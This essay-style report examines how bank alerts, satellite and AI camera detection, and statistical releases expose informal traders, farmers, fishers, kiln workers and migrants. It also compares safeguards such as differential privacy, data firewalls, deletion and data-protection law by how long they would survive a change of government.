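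Hawala, a way of sending money through brokers, is cheap and reaches places without banks. It can be lawful, and in Britain a broker may operate openly after registering and agreeing to check customers. It also suits people who want to hide where money came from, because the records are split between two brokers and the settlement between them doesn't match any single customer's transfer. Governments have good reason to want more of these transfers on record.

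Most brokers still need a bank account, and so do many savings groups. Banks have to check for money laundering, and their software flags patterns such as many small deposits from different people followed by one large withdrawal. In a savings group, twelve women might each pay $200 a month to a treasurer, who sends the $2,400 to the member whose turn it is. The account's records then show deposits from twelve seemingly unrelated people and a balance that is gone by the next day. The same kind of trace helped researchers identify informal merchants in Rwanda, but here it makes the treasurer look like a money launderer.

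An employee who checks the alert might clear it in minutes by asking the treasurer. If the bank has already decided to report her, it generally isn't allowed to tell her, and she may learn only that her account has closed. A trader in Karnataka could at least bring her purchase bills to the tax office. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. That total doesn't show how many concerned savings groups or family remittances, so the size of this problem is unknown.

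The consequences for hawala are better documented. In November 2001 the United States froze the assets of al-Barakaat, a Somali money transfer company, on suspicion that it financed al-Qaeda. Staff of the 9/11 Commission later found that investigators had been unable to substantiate the link. By then, many families had lost their usual way of receiving money. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of several hundred money transfer firms because it thought the whole business too risky. One of them was Dahabshiil, the largest firm serving Somalis, which was registered and regulated.

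Dahabshiil lost its bank even though it had done what advocates of visibility ask for. It won a temporary court order in November 2013, but a settlement the following April only gave it time to make other arrangements. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules, has warned banks against dropping whole classes of customers, partly because the transfers then move to channels that nobody monitors. Unlike in the Karnataka case, the customers don't choose to leave; the institution drives them out to protect itself from a fine.

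### What makes a trader stay

A rough calculation shows that even a small risk of a tax notice can lead traders to stop accepting phone payments. A trader in Karnataka with taxable sales of 40 lakh rupees and a profit of 3 lakh would lose about 15,000 rupees of profit a year if refusing phone payments drove away 5 per cent of her customers. A notice taxing one year's sales at 18 per cent would cost her 7.2 lakh. If taking only cash keeps her hidden from the tax authorities, a 3 per cent chance of such a notice is enough to make her refuse phone payments.

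Under the 1 per cent scheme she would pay 40,000 rupees, which is still more than 15,000, so a trader with few phone customers may prefer cash even under mild rules. But if a fifth of her customers would go elsewhere, refusing UPI would cost her 60,000 rupees, and registering would be the better choice. This fits Mehta's observation that phone payments lasted longest among customers who were used to them. It also suggests that some of the apparent loyalty to digital payments is due to a lack of alternatives.

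The amount and timing of the tax bill matter more than how accurately software finds traders. Karnataka's traders turned to cash when old receipts produced large, sudden tax demands, and their associations agreed to register once the state dropped the arrears and offered a small future tax. Warning a trader before she crosses the tax threshold would cost little, and the Takshashila Institution proposes that payment apps do this automatically. The state already had four years of receipts and could have begun by writing to traders about the following year's tax.

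People also need a chance to correct the record before they are penalised. Hadimani could prove that he sold vegetables, but a bank customer who is never told about an alert can't explain it. Lending circles that report payments are the clearest case of people entering the formal system willingly, since members agree beforehand, know who will receive the information and can hope for a cheaper loan. But even there the gain went mainly to people without debts, and a member who is already behind on payments may still do better borrowing from a neighbour who records the loan in a notebook.

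## Does detection from above help people who live off the land or in unplanned settlements?

Satellites photograph a farmer's field without her permission, and she can't opt out the way a trader can take down a payment code. She can object only once someone uses the image to map her land, and her objection counts only if that person has to consider it.

Pictures from above also leave out most of what distinguishes subsistence from business. They show the size and shape of a clearing, boat or roof, but not who owns it, who works there or where the money goes.

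### Gold pits in the rainforest

Small-scale gold miners clear trees and soil and leave muddy pools that stand out against rainforest. Image models can find these pits in free satellite pictures, and radar works even through cloud. Classifying the pits is harder. *ELDOR* (2026) is a benchmark for illegal gold mining in the Amazon, but a pit looks the same whether or not the miner has a permit, so an analyst also needs a map of concessions and reserves. *LAMES* (2026) covers both large-scale and artisanal mines, but an "artisanal" mine can be a family with shovels or an investor's crew with three excavators. Someone panning on a riverbank barely changes the landscape, so satellites tend to miss the poorest miners and detect those with machines.

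Detection from above suits officials who want to stop mining machines. In February 2019 Peru sent about 1,500 police and soldiers into La Pampa, an illegal mining area beside a nature reserve in the Amazon. Satellite images later showed that mining had fallen steeply there and grown elsewhere in the region. The operation also drove out labourers, cooks and shopkeepers who owned no machinery.

In 2017 Ghana suspended all small-scale mining, licensed or not, for well over a year. Even a map that perfectly separated legal pits from illegal ones wouldn't have protected the licence holders.

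### Clearings that grow back

Shifting cultivators clear a patch of forest, farm it for a few years and then leave it to regrow. Just after the trees come down, the patch can look like the start of a cattle ranch. Several years of images would show the difference, since only the cultivators' patch turns back into forest, but forest alerts are meant to let someone act within days or weeks.

Old aerial photographs can also mislead. A 1998 cabinet resolution in Thailand let people stay in protected forests if they had farmed there before the land became protected, and officials checked their claims against such photographs. A field lying fallow when the plane flew over could look like untouched forest.

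Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021) ran an experiment with 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon, about half of which received satellite alerts. Trained and paid residents visited the places flagged and reported to the community's assembly, which decided whether to deal with the matter itself or call the authorities. Unlike the software, the residents could recognise a neighbour's garden. Communities that received alerts lost about half as much forest as the others in the first year, though the effect was smaller in the second. Because they also received training and wages, the alerts alone may have achieved less.

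### Coordinates for a coffee plot

Under the EU Deforestation Regulation, farmers do hand over data, but they have little choice. Seven commodities, and many products made from them, cannot enter the EU market if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. Importers must file the coordinates of every plot. A single point is enough for plots of up to four hectares, while larger ones generally need an outline. The coordinates must have six decimal places, a precision of about 11 centimetres on the ground. A cooperative whose 5,000 members each grow coffee on a hectare or two would have to supply at least 5,000 points.

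An importer or inspector can then compare each point with satellite images from 2020 and later. Coffee and cocoa often grow under taller trees, so a model may mistake an old farm for forest and later pruning or replanting for deforestation. Having only a single point makes this worse, because the software has to estimate where the plot ends.

After repeated delays, the EU's deforestation law is about to take effect. Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, reported that a September webinar for Australian exporters seemed to have removed any doubt. Mercer (2026), in *EU deforestation deadline puts coffee traceability to the test*, wrote that the rules apply to large and medium-sized companies from 30 December 2026 and to most micro and small ones from 30 June 2027. The later date doesn't necessarily help a small grower outside Europe, Mercer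 added, because a larger EU buyer may ask for her records before then.

Since an amendment in December 2025, small growers can give a postal address instead of coordinates if they sell directly into the EU market from a country the EU rates as low-risk. A cocoa farmer in Côte d'Ivoire who sells through a cooperative doesn't qualify, because the sale isn't direct and the EU doesn't rate the country as low-risk.

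The law makes no exception for subsistence farmers, although clearing two hectares to feed a family differs from clearing 2,000 for soya. It also requires crops to comply with the laws of the place where they were grown, including land law, which is difficult for a farmer without title. A buyer who finds her plot too hard to check can buy elsewhere, and she may never learn that a satellite map was the reason. Reuters reported in December 2023 that European orders for coffee from small Ethiopian farms were already falling. IISD's *Smallholders and the European Union Deforestation Regulation* discusses ways to support smallholders' "continued inclusion" in these supply chains. It won't be clear how many will lose their buyers until the rules have been in force for a while.

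### Boats that radar misses

Large ships broadcast their position by radio, using a system designed to prevent collisions. To find ships that don't, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) trained a model to detect ships in satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021, then compared each ship's position with the broadcasts from that moment. About three-quarters of the industrial fishing vessels they found were not publicly tracked. Many of these were fishing lawfully, because countries differ on which boats must broadcast, and some boats report only to their own government.

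More recent work has used the method to check marine reserves. Seguin and colleagues (2025) found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of the coastal protected areas they examined. About two-thirds of the vessels were untracked. In the same issue of *Science*, Raynor and colleagues (2025) found very little industrial fishing in areas that ban it. Both findings can be true because many protected areas allow fishing.

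The radar images miss most boats shorter than about 15 metres, including nearly all small-scale fishing boats. This can help small-scale fishers. Ghana reserves its coastal waters for small boats and in 2025 widened that zone from six nautical miles to twelve. A vessel clearly visible on radar five miles from shore is therefore probably a trawler that shouldn't be there, and a patrol can pursue it without knowing anything about the small boats.

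Going undetected can also harm people. A planner who used the same map to choose a site for a wind farm or a new reserve might see empty water where hundreds of canoes fish. The canoe crews could object only if they heard about the plan.

Small boats become visible when governments make them carry trackers. In Indonesia, fishers protested in early 2025 about the price of the device and its yearly airtime, and the fisheries ministry postponed the requirement for boats of up to 30 gross tons. India has been fitting boats with 100,000 free transponders, which can also send distress messages and warn crews when they near another country's waters. A 2023 EU law extends tracking to boats under 12 metres, though governments may exempt some of the smallest until the end of 2029.

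A tracker gives a fisher evidence if an inspector accuses her of entering a reserve. It also records her best fishing grounds, which she may have spent years keeping secret from competitors. The trade-off is better for her when the device is free and she can see her own data.

### Roofs, titles and demolition

Drones and satellites can map an unplanned settlement in days. In the Indian state of Odisha, a 2017 law granted land rights to people living in urban slums, and the government then photographed the settlements by drone. Surveyors went door to door with residents' associations to find out which family lived in which house. Tens of thousands of families have received certificates, which they can pass on to their children or use to secure a loan but can't sell.

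Egypt uses similar images to find buildings to demolish. A central office compares satellite images taken at different times and reports any new construction to local authorities. They check whether it has a permit and demolish it if it doesn't, often before the builders have finished.

Faster detection can deprive a family of a court hearing before it is removed. South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled in December 2024 that a city may remove people without a court order only while they are still in the act of taking over the land. A city that finds a new shack within hours may be able to clear it immediately. If it finds the same shack a month later, it has to go to court, where the family can put its case.

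Aerial images also don't show who profits from a building. Zinnbauer (2020) writes in *Urbanisation, informality, and corruption* that much informal housing in sub-Saharan Africa consists of small rental units with absentee landlords, and that in China developers and local officials put up large estates without permits. If a programme gives title to whoever owns the building, tenants gain little, but they are the first to lose their homes in a demolition. Zinnbauer concluded that drones and satellites could help against corruption "when deployed by the right users".

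### San José's camera car

In December 2023, a city-owned Toyota fitted with half a dozen cameras began driving around southern San José, California. Four companies' programs searched the footage for vehicles that people were living in. The Star's *This US city is using AI to detect homeless camps* (2024) reported that officials hoped to connect homeless people with services, while advocates feared that the city would clear camps and impound the vehicles people lived in.

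The programs were poor at identifying lived-in vehicles. The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports accuracy of 97 per cent for potholes, 70 per cent for recreational vehicles (RVs) and 12.5 per cent for lived-in vehicles. Software can recognise an RV by its shape, but it has to infer whether anyone sleeps inside from clues such as a covered window. The city dropped the detection of encampments because of privacy concerns and limited capacity, but some people still worried that the program could mistake a camp for rubbish.

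City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* barred staff from using the footage to identify anyone or investigate immigration status, and required them to delete it or blur faces and number plates within a month. But police could ask for stored footage, and the permitted uses included parking violations and abandoned vehicles. So from the start, the rules would have allowed passing a lived-in RV's location to parking officers.

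Residents could comment on the project online. Arias, of the non-profit US Ignite, reports that the city aimed its webinars at people directly affected, such as members of bicycle clubs. Someone who sleeps in a van is affected more than a cyclist, and commenting on a programme doesn't give her a way to dispute its findings about her van.

San José went on to clear its streets by other means. *Parking and Lived-In Vehicle Enforcement* (Ristow, 2026), a memo from the city's transport director, reports that the citywide count of RVs and trailers that seemed occupied fell from about 960 in autumn 2024 to about 385 in spring 2026. The enforcement programmes in the memo towed roughly 140 RVs and trailers over that period, so most of the other 435 or so that disappeared from the count probably moved.

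The counts gave the city the kind of map the camera trial was supposed to produce, though nothing in the memo connects them to the trial. Officers used the map to decide which vehicles to investigate. They opened nearly 1,400 investigations in five months. Almost a quarter of the vehicles with known plates came up three times or more, which suggests the same people were moving from street to street.

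Neighbours had real complaints, and a councilmember told San José Spotlight about fires, illegal dumping and blocked streets. The city moved some people from its largest encampment into converted motels. But the outlet's *RV bans in San Jose reduce vehicles on streets by 60%* also reports that the city doesn't track where displaced people go. One resident's friend lost his RV when it was towed and now lives on the street. The city used to post signs at least a week before clearing a road so outreach workers could visit first. It now mainly issues citations without advance notice, giving people 72 hours to move.

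Dallas began testing AI cameras on rubbish trucks in April 2026 to flag breaches of property rules and give each home a "blight score", according to TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations*. An owner who can't afford to mend a roof could get as bad a score as a landlord who chooses not to mend one.

### Brick kilns and the people who work in them

Brick kilns in South Asia often rely on forced labour. Workers commonly take an advance from the owner and can't leave until they have paid it off. The kilns are large and have a distinctive shape, and researchers began mapping them by satellite partly to find these workers.

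The maps are now good but still need checking. *Eye in the Sky* (2024) used an image model to find 19,579 new kilns in nine Indian states, and the team verified each one by hand. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (Nazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared methods using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for a perfect model. The best model scored 0.79, while a satellite-image model with little training on kilns scored between 0.45 and 0.53. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the best model sorted places already marked on a map and the other worked from raw images.

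Locating a kiln from above does not show whether it uses forced labour. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Profit Motives, Working Conditions, and Labor Trafficking* describes a survey of kilns in Bangladesh. At nearly half of them, at least one worker in six met the US government's criteria for trafficking. An inspector with a kiln map would therefore have a good chance of finding victims, but would still have to talk to the workers to identify them.

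In India, the map of brick kilns went first to pollution regulators. *How a GeoAI platform is helping target brick kiln hotspots*, from the UN's development agency (UNDP), reports that regulators in Punjab and Bihar adopted the platform, with Bihar planning to cover almost 9,000 kilns, while partnerships on labour were still under discussion. By 2026 the platform also included a tool for choosing where to send labour inspectors, according to *Scaling Worker Protection Through GeoAI and Conversational AI* (Boyd, 2026). Boyd, whose university helped build the platform, also describes a chatbot that tells kiln workers their rights, but gives no figures for workers freed or paid.

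A pollution regulator can leave brick workers worse off by closing their kiln. In Changemakr Asia's *Pollution clampdown on Delhi kilns threatens brick workers' future*, an official said that the number of kilns in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, had halved in six years, and that nobody had counted the workers who lost their jobs or planned any support for them. BSS (2026), Bangladesh's national news agency, reports that workers and neighbours in Bagerhat lay down in the road in March 2026 when a mobile court arrived to demolish illegal kilns. They asked for a delay until after the Eid holiday. Neither account says that satellites led officials to the kilns.

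Workers in Brazil benefited more from detection. Charcoal makers in the Amazon burn illegally cut trees in rows of dome-shaped ovens, often with forced labour. A Stanford team trained software to recognise the ovens and gave its results to federal labour prosecutors. In an early round, the software identified 21 likely sites. According to Stanford, government partners investigated them further before a task force visited.

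According to Stanford's *Satellite data reveals hidden labor trafficking in Brazil* (2026), the tool has since revealed nearly 200 previously unknown sites, and prosecutors have inspected 130 of them. They carried out ten times as many raids as usual and rescued more than ten times as many workers. The number of rescues per raid hardly changed, which suggests that the map was about as good a guide as the tips prosecutors normally follow, and that most of the gain came from having many more places to inspect. The comparison is with typical years, not with a similar region that lacked the tool, so extra staff or money could explain part of the increase.

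Rescued workers in Brazil also receive three months of unemployment insurance, about $188 a month, according to Context's *In Brazil, charcoal industry fuels illegal deforestation and slavery*. That won't support a family for long, but it gives workers some income after they leave the site.

### What the recipient can do with the map

Better models would have changed few of these outcomes, which depended much more on the powers and duties of whoever received the map. In San José, officers cleared the streets after the software failed, by searching in person. Brazil's labour prosecutors exist to protect the people in the images, whereas a pollution board can shut a kiln but has no duty to the people who work there. Without the 2017 law, Odisha's drone survey would have been a list of families living on land they didn't own, which officials could have used to plan demolitions.

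A hearing matters most when the decision depends on something a camera can't show, such as whether a field is fallow or a van is someone's home. The villagers in Peru could settle such questions before anyone acted, while the coffee farmer depends on her buyer to ask.

Officials could agree in advance to ignore everything below a certain size, since size is the main thing the images show well. Radar already misses canoes because they are small, but that protection will disappear as images get sharper unless a rule replaces it. Such a rule would be easy to check and wouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill, although an investor could get around it by splitting one large mine into twenty small ones.

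## Which safeguards limit exposure, and which do not

A rule that makes officials ignore anything small would protect a canoe but not a settlement of a thousand roofs. Advocates of inclusion need stronger safeguards, because they want a health service to know where informal workers live without the police finding out. Statisticians designed most of the usual safeguards to protect individuals in a dataset. Informal communities also need protection from inferences about the whole group, such as that 400 people in one settlement work off the books. Removing names doesn't prevent these inferences, since researchers located Turkey's hazelnut pickers without any names.

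### Blank cells and bigger areas

Many statistical offices do not publish counts below a minimum. If the minimum is 10, and a district contains a hamlet with 6 informal workers and a settlement with 400, the office leaves the hamlet's cell blank but publishes the 400, so the rule does not protect the larger settlement. If the office also publishes the district total of 406, anyone can work out the hamlet's count by subtraction. To prevent this, the office has to blank a second cell, and small places that need a clinic lose the figures that would help them ask for one.

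Publishing figures only for larger areas, a form of coarsening, can hide a settlement. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of homes in one district had unlicensed kitchens, compared with 1 per cent in another. With only the combined figure of 10.5 per cent, an inspector wouldn't know which district to search, but a nurse wouldn't know which one to visit either.

Coarsened figures can also give away more than their publisher intends. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a blog post that six other researchers also signed, imagines a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling firm. The county publishes only totals that cover two firms at a time. Suppose the totals are:

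- 29 employees at South Bend's two firms
- 32 at the two breweries
- 21 at the two publicly owned firms, which are North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler.

The last two totals add up to 53. That sum counts North Bend's brewery twice and each of South Bend's firms once. Subtracting South Bend's 29 leaves 24, so North Bend's brewery has 12 employees. Given a total for North Bend as well, a reader could work out the exact number of employees at all four firms.

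### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. The organisation meets the limit by adding random noise to its results. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, set out the definition. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

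Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A looser version adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side. A smaller privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

Suppose a survey team counts 400 informal workers in a settlement and publishes the total with ε = 1. The usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each step of 1 away from it. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If one seamstress had stayed out of the survey, the true count would have been 399. Her presence or absence changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most about 2.7. Someone who began with even odds that she was in the survey could become at most 73 per cent sure.

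The noise does not hide the settlement. More than 99 per cent of the time, the reported count will be between 395 and 405. According to Kifer and colleagues, the guarantee for a group of *k* people weakens to *k* times ε. For 400 workers that is ε = 400, and e^400 has 174 digits, so the guarantee means nothing for them as a group. Protecting all 400 together at ε = 1 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 566. The survey might then report 1,100 workers or minus 150, which would be useless to both a nurse and an inspector.

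Differential privacy is designed to let people learn about populations, but a fact about a population can also expose a person. If 400 of a settlement's 500 adults work informally, an adult who gives an address there has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, even if she refused to answer the survey that produced the figure. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) showed that an attacker could infer individual traits from differentially private results without breaking the privacy guarantee. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) warns that the guarantee may not be enough for policymakers who must protect the profile of a whole community.

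Noise reduces accuracy most in small places. An error of 1.4 hardly matters in a count of 400 but is about a third of a count of 4. Repeated releases weaken the protection. If the survey published the settlement's count every week for a year with ε = 1 each time, the total ε could reach 52, and averaging the figures would cancel most of the noise.

### The American ban on noise

The US Census Bureau used swapping in the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, exchanging the records of similar households nearby. It used differential privacy for detailed results of the 2020 census. Both methods are now banned, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data Privacy Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order of 4 June, bans noise in everything the bureau publishes. It makes coarsening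 the preferred method and allows blank cells as a last resort.

The department told the broadcaster NPR that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its figures (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, republished by Michigan Public, 2026). Noise does produce odd results. A reader commenting on Dwork's post pointed to Kiryas Joel, a village of Hasidic Jews in New York State, where the 2020 census lists 17 Native Americans and outsiders can't tell whether they exist.

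Dwork and the other signatories think the order was politically motivated. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director. The group objected that differential privacy made it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", even if the census asked about citizenship. The quotation shows what one influential group wanted, but the order doesn't mention citizenship, and the law still forbids publishing data that identify a person.

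The ban also shows how much less data the bureau may be able to publish without adding noise. *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) reports that in the bureau's own simulation, only 10 per cent of the data in one set of workforce statistics could still appear without noise. The Census Project (2026) quotes an August notice in which the bureau said it could not yet give a release date for its main yearly survey because it was still assessing the order. Counties with a couple of hundred residents may disappear from the tables.

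No later government can remove the noise that the Census Bureau added to its 2020 tables, because copies are already widely distributed. But the bureau still has the original answers. In 1942 Congress lifted the confidentiality of census records, and the government used census data to help locate Japanese Americans for internment.

### Moving the dot, waiting and not collecting

Biodiversity databases blur the locations of threatened species to keep poachers away. iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings, shows a threatened orchid at a random point within the same 0.2-by-0.2-degree cell, which is about 22 kilometres on each side near the equator. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households in poorer countries, have long done something similar for people, shifting the published position of each cluster of households by up to 2 kilometres in towns and usually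 up to 5 in the countryside.

Randomly shifting a settlement's published coordinates protects it less than it would protect an orchid, because a settlement is visible in satellite images. If there is only one group of roofs within 5 kilometres of the published point, the settlement can still be identified. Shifting works better in a crowded city, where there may be dozens of settlements within 2 kilometres. The publisher also has to keep each shifted point fixed, because averaging many new random points would reveal the true location. Shifting has little effect on a study of a whole region, but a nurse can't use the shifted point to find a patient.

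Delaying the release of location data helps protect people who have moved on by the time it is published. An economist can still study a hazelnut harvest months later, when an inspector can no longer raid it. But pickers return to the same province every August, so last year's map is still a good guide to where they will be. Delay only postpones the exposure of a permanent settlement. It would also make forest alerts too late to be useful to communities like the Indigenous ones in Peru that used them to stop deforestation.

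Complete privacy is simple in theory, according to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024): "do not collect or use any data at all". This protects groups as well as individuals, but it can mean losing all the benefits of the data. Without phone records, Togo's cash programme would have missed more poor people. An agency that collects no data also can't stop another agency, or a company with a satellite, from collecting it.

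### Firewalls

If a service has to keep detailed records, a firewall can limit who gets them. The political philosopher Joseph Carens argued in *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013) that immigration authorities should not be able to use information from people who provide health care, schooling and police protection. He reasoned that it makes little sense to give people legal rights they don't dare to use. In *The Case for "Firewall" Protections for Irregular Migrants* (2015), François Crépeau, then the UN's special rapporteur on the human rights of migrants, and Bethany Hastie added that everyone gains when migrants report crimes and get infectious diseases treated.

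Defenders of equal enforcement correctly object that a firewall makes one part of the state act without information that another part has. But the state still has other ways to enforce immigration law, and a legislature that grants emergency care to people without status presumably wants them to use it.

New York's limits on police cooperation with deportations largely held under pressure. ICE, the federal deportation agency, often sends police a detainer, a request to hold someone past the time of release. NYPD's *Summary of Statistics on ICE Detainers* reports 9,645 such requests between July 2025 and June 2026, and the police honoured none of them under a 2017 local law.

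City of New York's *EO 13 Report of Audit Findings and Recommendations* counts 5,567 ICE arrests in the area between 20 January 2025 and 10 March 2026, 71 per cent more than in an earlier period of the same length. More than half took place at an immigration court, where people had come for their own cases. The city's firewall kept its jails from becoming another source of arrests, but it couldn't protect people whom the federal government could find through its own appointment lists.

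In 2013, as a new health insurance law took effect, ICE issued a memo promising not to use applicants' information for immigration enforcement, but the promise did not hold. *Medicaid Data Sharing with ICE* (2026), from CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, reports that ICE began formally requesting Medicaid data in June 2025, while the memo was still in place. In August a judge found that the agencies had not properly reasoned through the policy change, and in October ICE rescinded the memo. The data it wanted included past use of emergency care, so people who had trusted the promise years earlier were exposed too.

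The New York rule was a law that the city's police had to follow, while ICE had written the 2013 promise itself and could withdraw it.

### Limits on purpose, and a chance to object

New York's rules on sharing information are weaker than its rule on detainers because they make exceptions for criminal investigations. In March 2025, federal agents asked the police for records of Leqaa Kordia's earlier arrest, saying they needed them for a money laundering investigation. The records then appeared in civil immigration proceedings against her, according to the NYC Department of Investigation. Rules that depend on the purpose of a request only work if the requester is honest about it, and the police had no easy way to check.

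Safeguards can also fail when individual officials disclose records or approve their disclosure. Grench (2026), in *Mamdani Promised to Protect Immigrant Data. Will it Be Enough?*, reports testimony that the city's child welfare agency gave a mother's information to ICE after she asked shelter workers for therapy for her family. The city's chief privacy officer, whom the mayor appoints, may also approve a disclosure as "in the best interests of the city". One expert suggested requiring ICE to get a separate warrant for each person whose records it wants. That would slow searches for large numbers of people but still let ICE pursue a single suspect.

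Notice and a chance to object help most when software has confused two people. A woman who shares a surname and a guessed birth date with a stranger can show that the match is wrong. These safeguards help much less when the inference is correct, or when it concerns a neighbourhood and nobody knows whom to notify. A city could post its map of unlicensed kitchens and hold a hearing before acting on it, but that would show landlords and thieves where the kitchens are. It would be safer to give the map to a tenants' group or an independent advocate first, though that takes time and residents would have to trust whoever received it.

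### Deleting the file

New York City's identity card, IDNYC, is open to residents whatever their immigration status. Applicants had to show documents such as foreign passports, visas and leases. The 2014 law behind the card let the city keep scanned copies for two years. Officials then had to decide by 31 December 2016 whether they still needed the copies. If they decided they didn't, or made no decision, the city had to destroy them.

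Donald Trump won the presidency seven weeks before that deadline. Two members of the State Assembly asked for the application files and sued to stop the city from destroying them, according to the state court ruling *Matter of Castorina v New York City Human Resources Admin* (Bannon, 2019). A judge briefly blocked the destruction, but another ruling in April 2017 rejected the lawsuit, and the city shredded the applications.

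Bannon upheld the city's refusal to hand over the files, on three grounds. Releasing them would invade applicants' privacy, it could endanger some applicants, and blacking out the personal details in 886,491 documents would take more than 66,000 hours, or about four and a half minutes per document. The third ground, like practical obscurity, depended on how much labor the task required. Software could now do much of that work, so this ground is weaker today, though the first two would still hold.

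The city now keeps much less information about applicants, but still keeps some. The NYC Human Resources Administration's *New York City Identity Card Program Quarterly Report* (2026) says the programme gave law enforcement no applicant information in the first three months of the year. It also describes software that compares each new applicant's photograph with those of earlier applicants to catch duplicates, so the photographs still exist. Deletion also makes fraud harder to investigate, because investigators can't go back to an old passport scan.

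IDNYC also protects its holders by being widely used. More than 1.9 million people have had a card, about a quarter of eligible New Yorkers, and it comes with library access and free museum memberships. Carrying one is therefore weak evidence of a person's immigration status. If only undocumented people wanted the card, carrying it would identify them, however carefully the city guarded its files.

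Chicago started with a stricter rule but unintentionally weakened it. WTTW News' *Chicago to Stop Accepting Online Applications for Municipal IDs After ICE Subpoena* reports that the city's 2017 ordinance forbade officials to keep applicants' personal information. Clerks checked documents in person and returned them. In December 2024 the city added online applications, which state law required the city to keep, and ICE later subpoenaed the applicants' records. The city refused to hand them over and closed the online form. Such a refusal can fail in court, as New York's did over residents of a Bronx shelter, but a court cannot order a city to produce records it never kept.

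### Rules for aid agencies

Humanitarian rules come closest to treating information about a group as dangerous in itself. Under guidance from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, data is sensitive if exposing it could cause harm in a particular place, even if it identifies nobody. Revealing a camp's location may be harmless in one country but help an armed group in another. Aid agencies are supposed to agree locally on how sensitive each kind of data is and who may receive it, but a small charity outside the agreement may then not learn where people need water.

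These rules don't bind the government that hosts the aid agencies. The UN's refugee agency and Bangladesh jointly registered Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given details of at least 830,000 of them to Myanmar so that it could assess them for return. The agency said it had asked for refugees' permission, but most of those Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them about the sharing.

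### What the law reaches

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whatever their nationality or immigration status. It also covers inferences, so a prediction about someone's health based on her shopping counts as health data, as IAPP explains. But the regulation only covers data about identifiable people, so a map showing only that a district has many informal kitchens usually falls outside it. National laws can also require public bodies to share personal data. German law obliges most of them to report people without legal status to the immigration authorities, though it has exempted schools since 2011.

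The EU's AI Act could do more for groups, but as of December 2026 the relevant duties don't yet apply. The Act classes many systems for law enforcement and migration control as high-risk. Before using such a system, public bodies will generally have to assess which "categories of natural persons and groups" it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the National Law Review.

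Even then, the act will leave gaps. The migration category covers tools that detect or identify people, so an agency could argue that software which only ranks neighbourhoods is outside it. The act's ban on predicting crime from a person's profile, in force since February 2025, also applies to individuals, not places. Police and immigration agencies will register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public can't see.

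The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how US federal agencies share records, but it leaves out the people most at risk because it covers only citizens and lawful permanent residents. The computer-matching law, an amendment to that act, has the same limit and deals mainly with checks on benefits and federal payrolls. The Department of Homeland Security used to extend some Privacy Act protections to other immigrants as a matter of policy, until an executive order in January 2017 required agencies to stop. The older rules on tax returns protect every filer and proved much more effective in court.

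A new law can also look complete but protect poor people badly. *When Data Protection Fails to Protect* (Saha, Chan and Sultana, 2026) analyses three ordinances that Bangladesh adopted in 2025. The main one gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data, but its core duties on consent and lawful processing don't apply to national security, law enforcement or taxation. These are the uses an unregistered trader has most reason to fear. The regulator is attached to the prime minister's office, and the prime minister chairs the board above it. The board has one civil society seat, and the government can remove whoever holds it.

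The rights are also written for people who have their own phone and account. Many Bangladeshis share a phone or ask a shopkeeper, relative or charity worker to fill in forms for them. Saha and colleagues call these helpers "human bridges". If a shopkeeper keeps a customer's password and misuses it, the ordinance doesn't make clear who is responsible, and the customer may get the blame for sharing it. Saha and colleagues want the law to recognise such helpers. Recognition could make helpers accountable, but a register of them would also put another informal trade on a list. A duty on anyone who handles another person's documents might be safer.

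The analysis relies on legal texts and published reports, not interviews, and the ordinances are very new. So it is better evidence of how the law could fail someone who uses a shared phone than of how often this has happened.

### What survives an election

Safeguards differ greatly in how easily a new government can remove them. The table ranks them from the most durable to the least.

| Safeguard | What a new government would have to do | Does it hide a settlement of 400 workers? |
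|---|---|---|
| Never collecting the data | Start collecting, which takes time and cooperation | Yes, unless another source shows it |
| Deleting the data | Collect it again, if no copies survive | Yes, with the same exception |
| Noise or larger areas in tables already published | Go back to the original files, if they still exist | Noise doesn't; larger areas often do |
| Conditions written into a statute | Change the law, or break it and risk losing in court | Only if the statute covers group data |
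| Agency rules on future statistics | Sign an order | Depends on the method |
| Memos and promises | Withdraw them | Rarely |

Humanitarian agreements belong near the bottom of the table because a host government can ignore them without repealing anything. AI companies' usage policies belong there too, because a company can change its policy by itself. Statutes are harder to undo, which can also hurt informal communities. CHLPI notes that Louisiana now requires state agencies to report noncitizens who apply for benefits, and a more sympathetic governor couldn't end that requirement alone.

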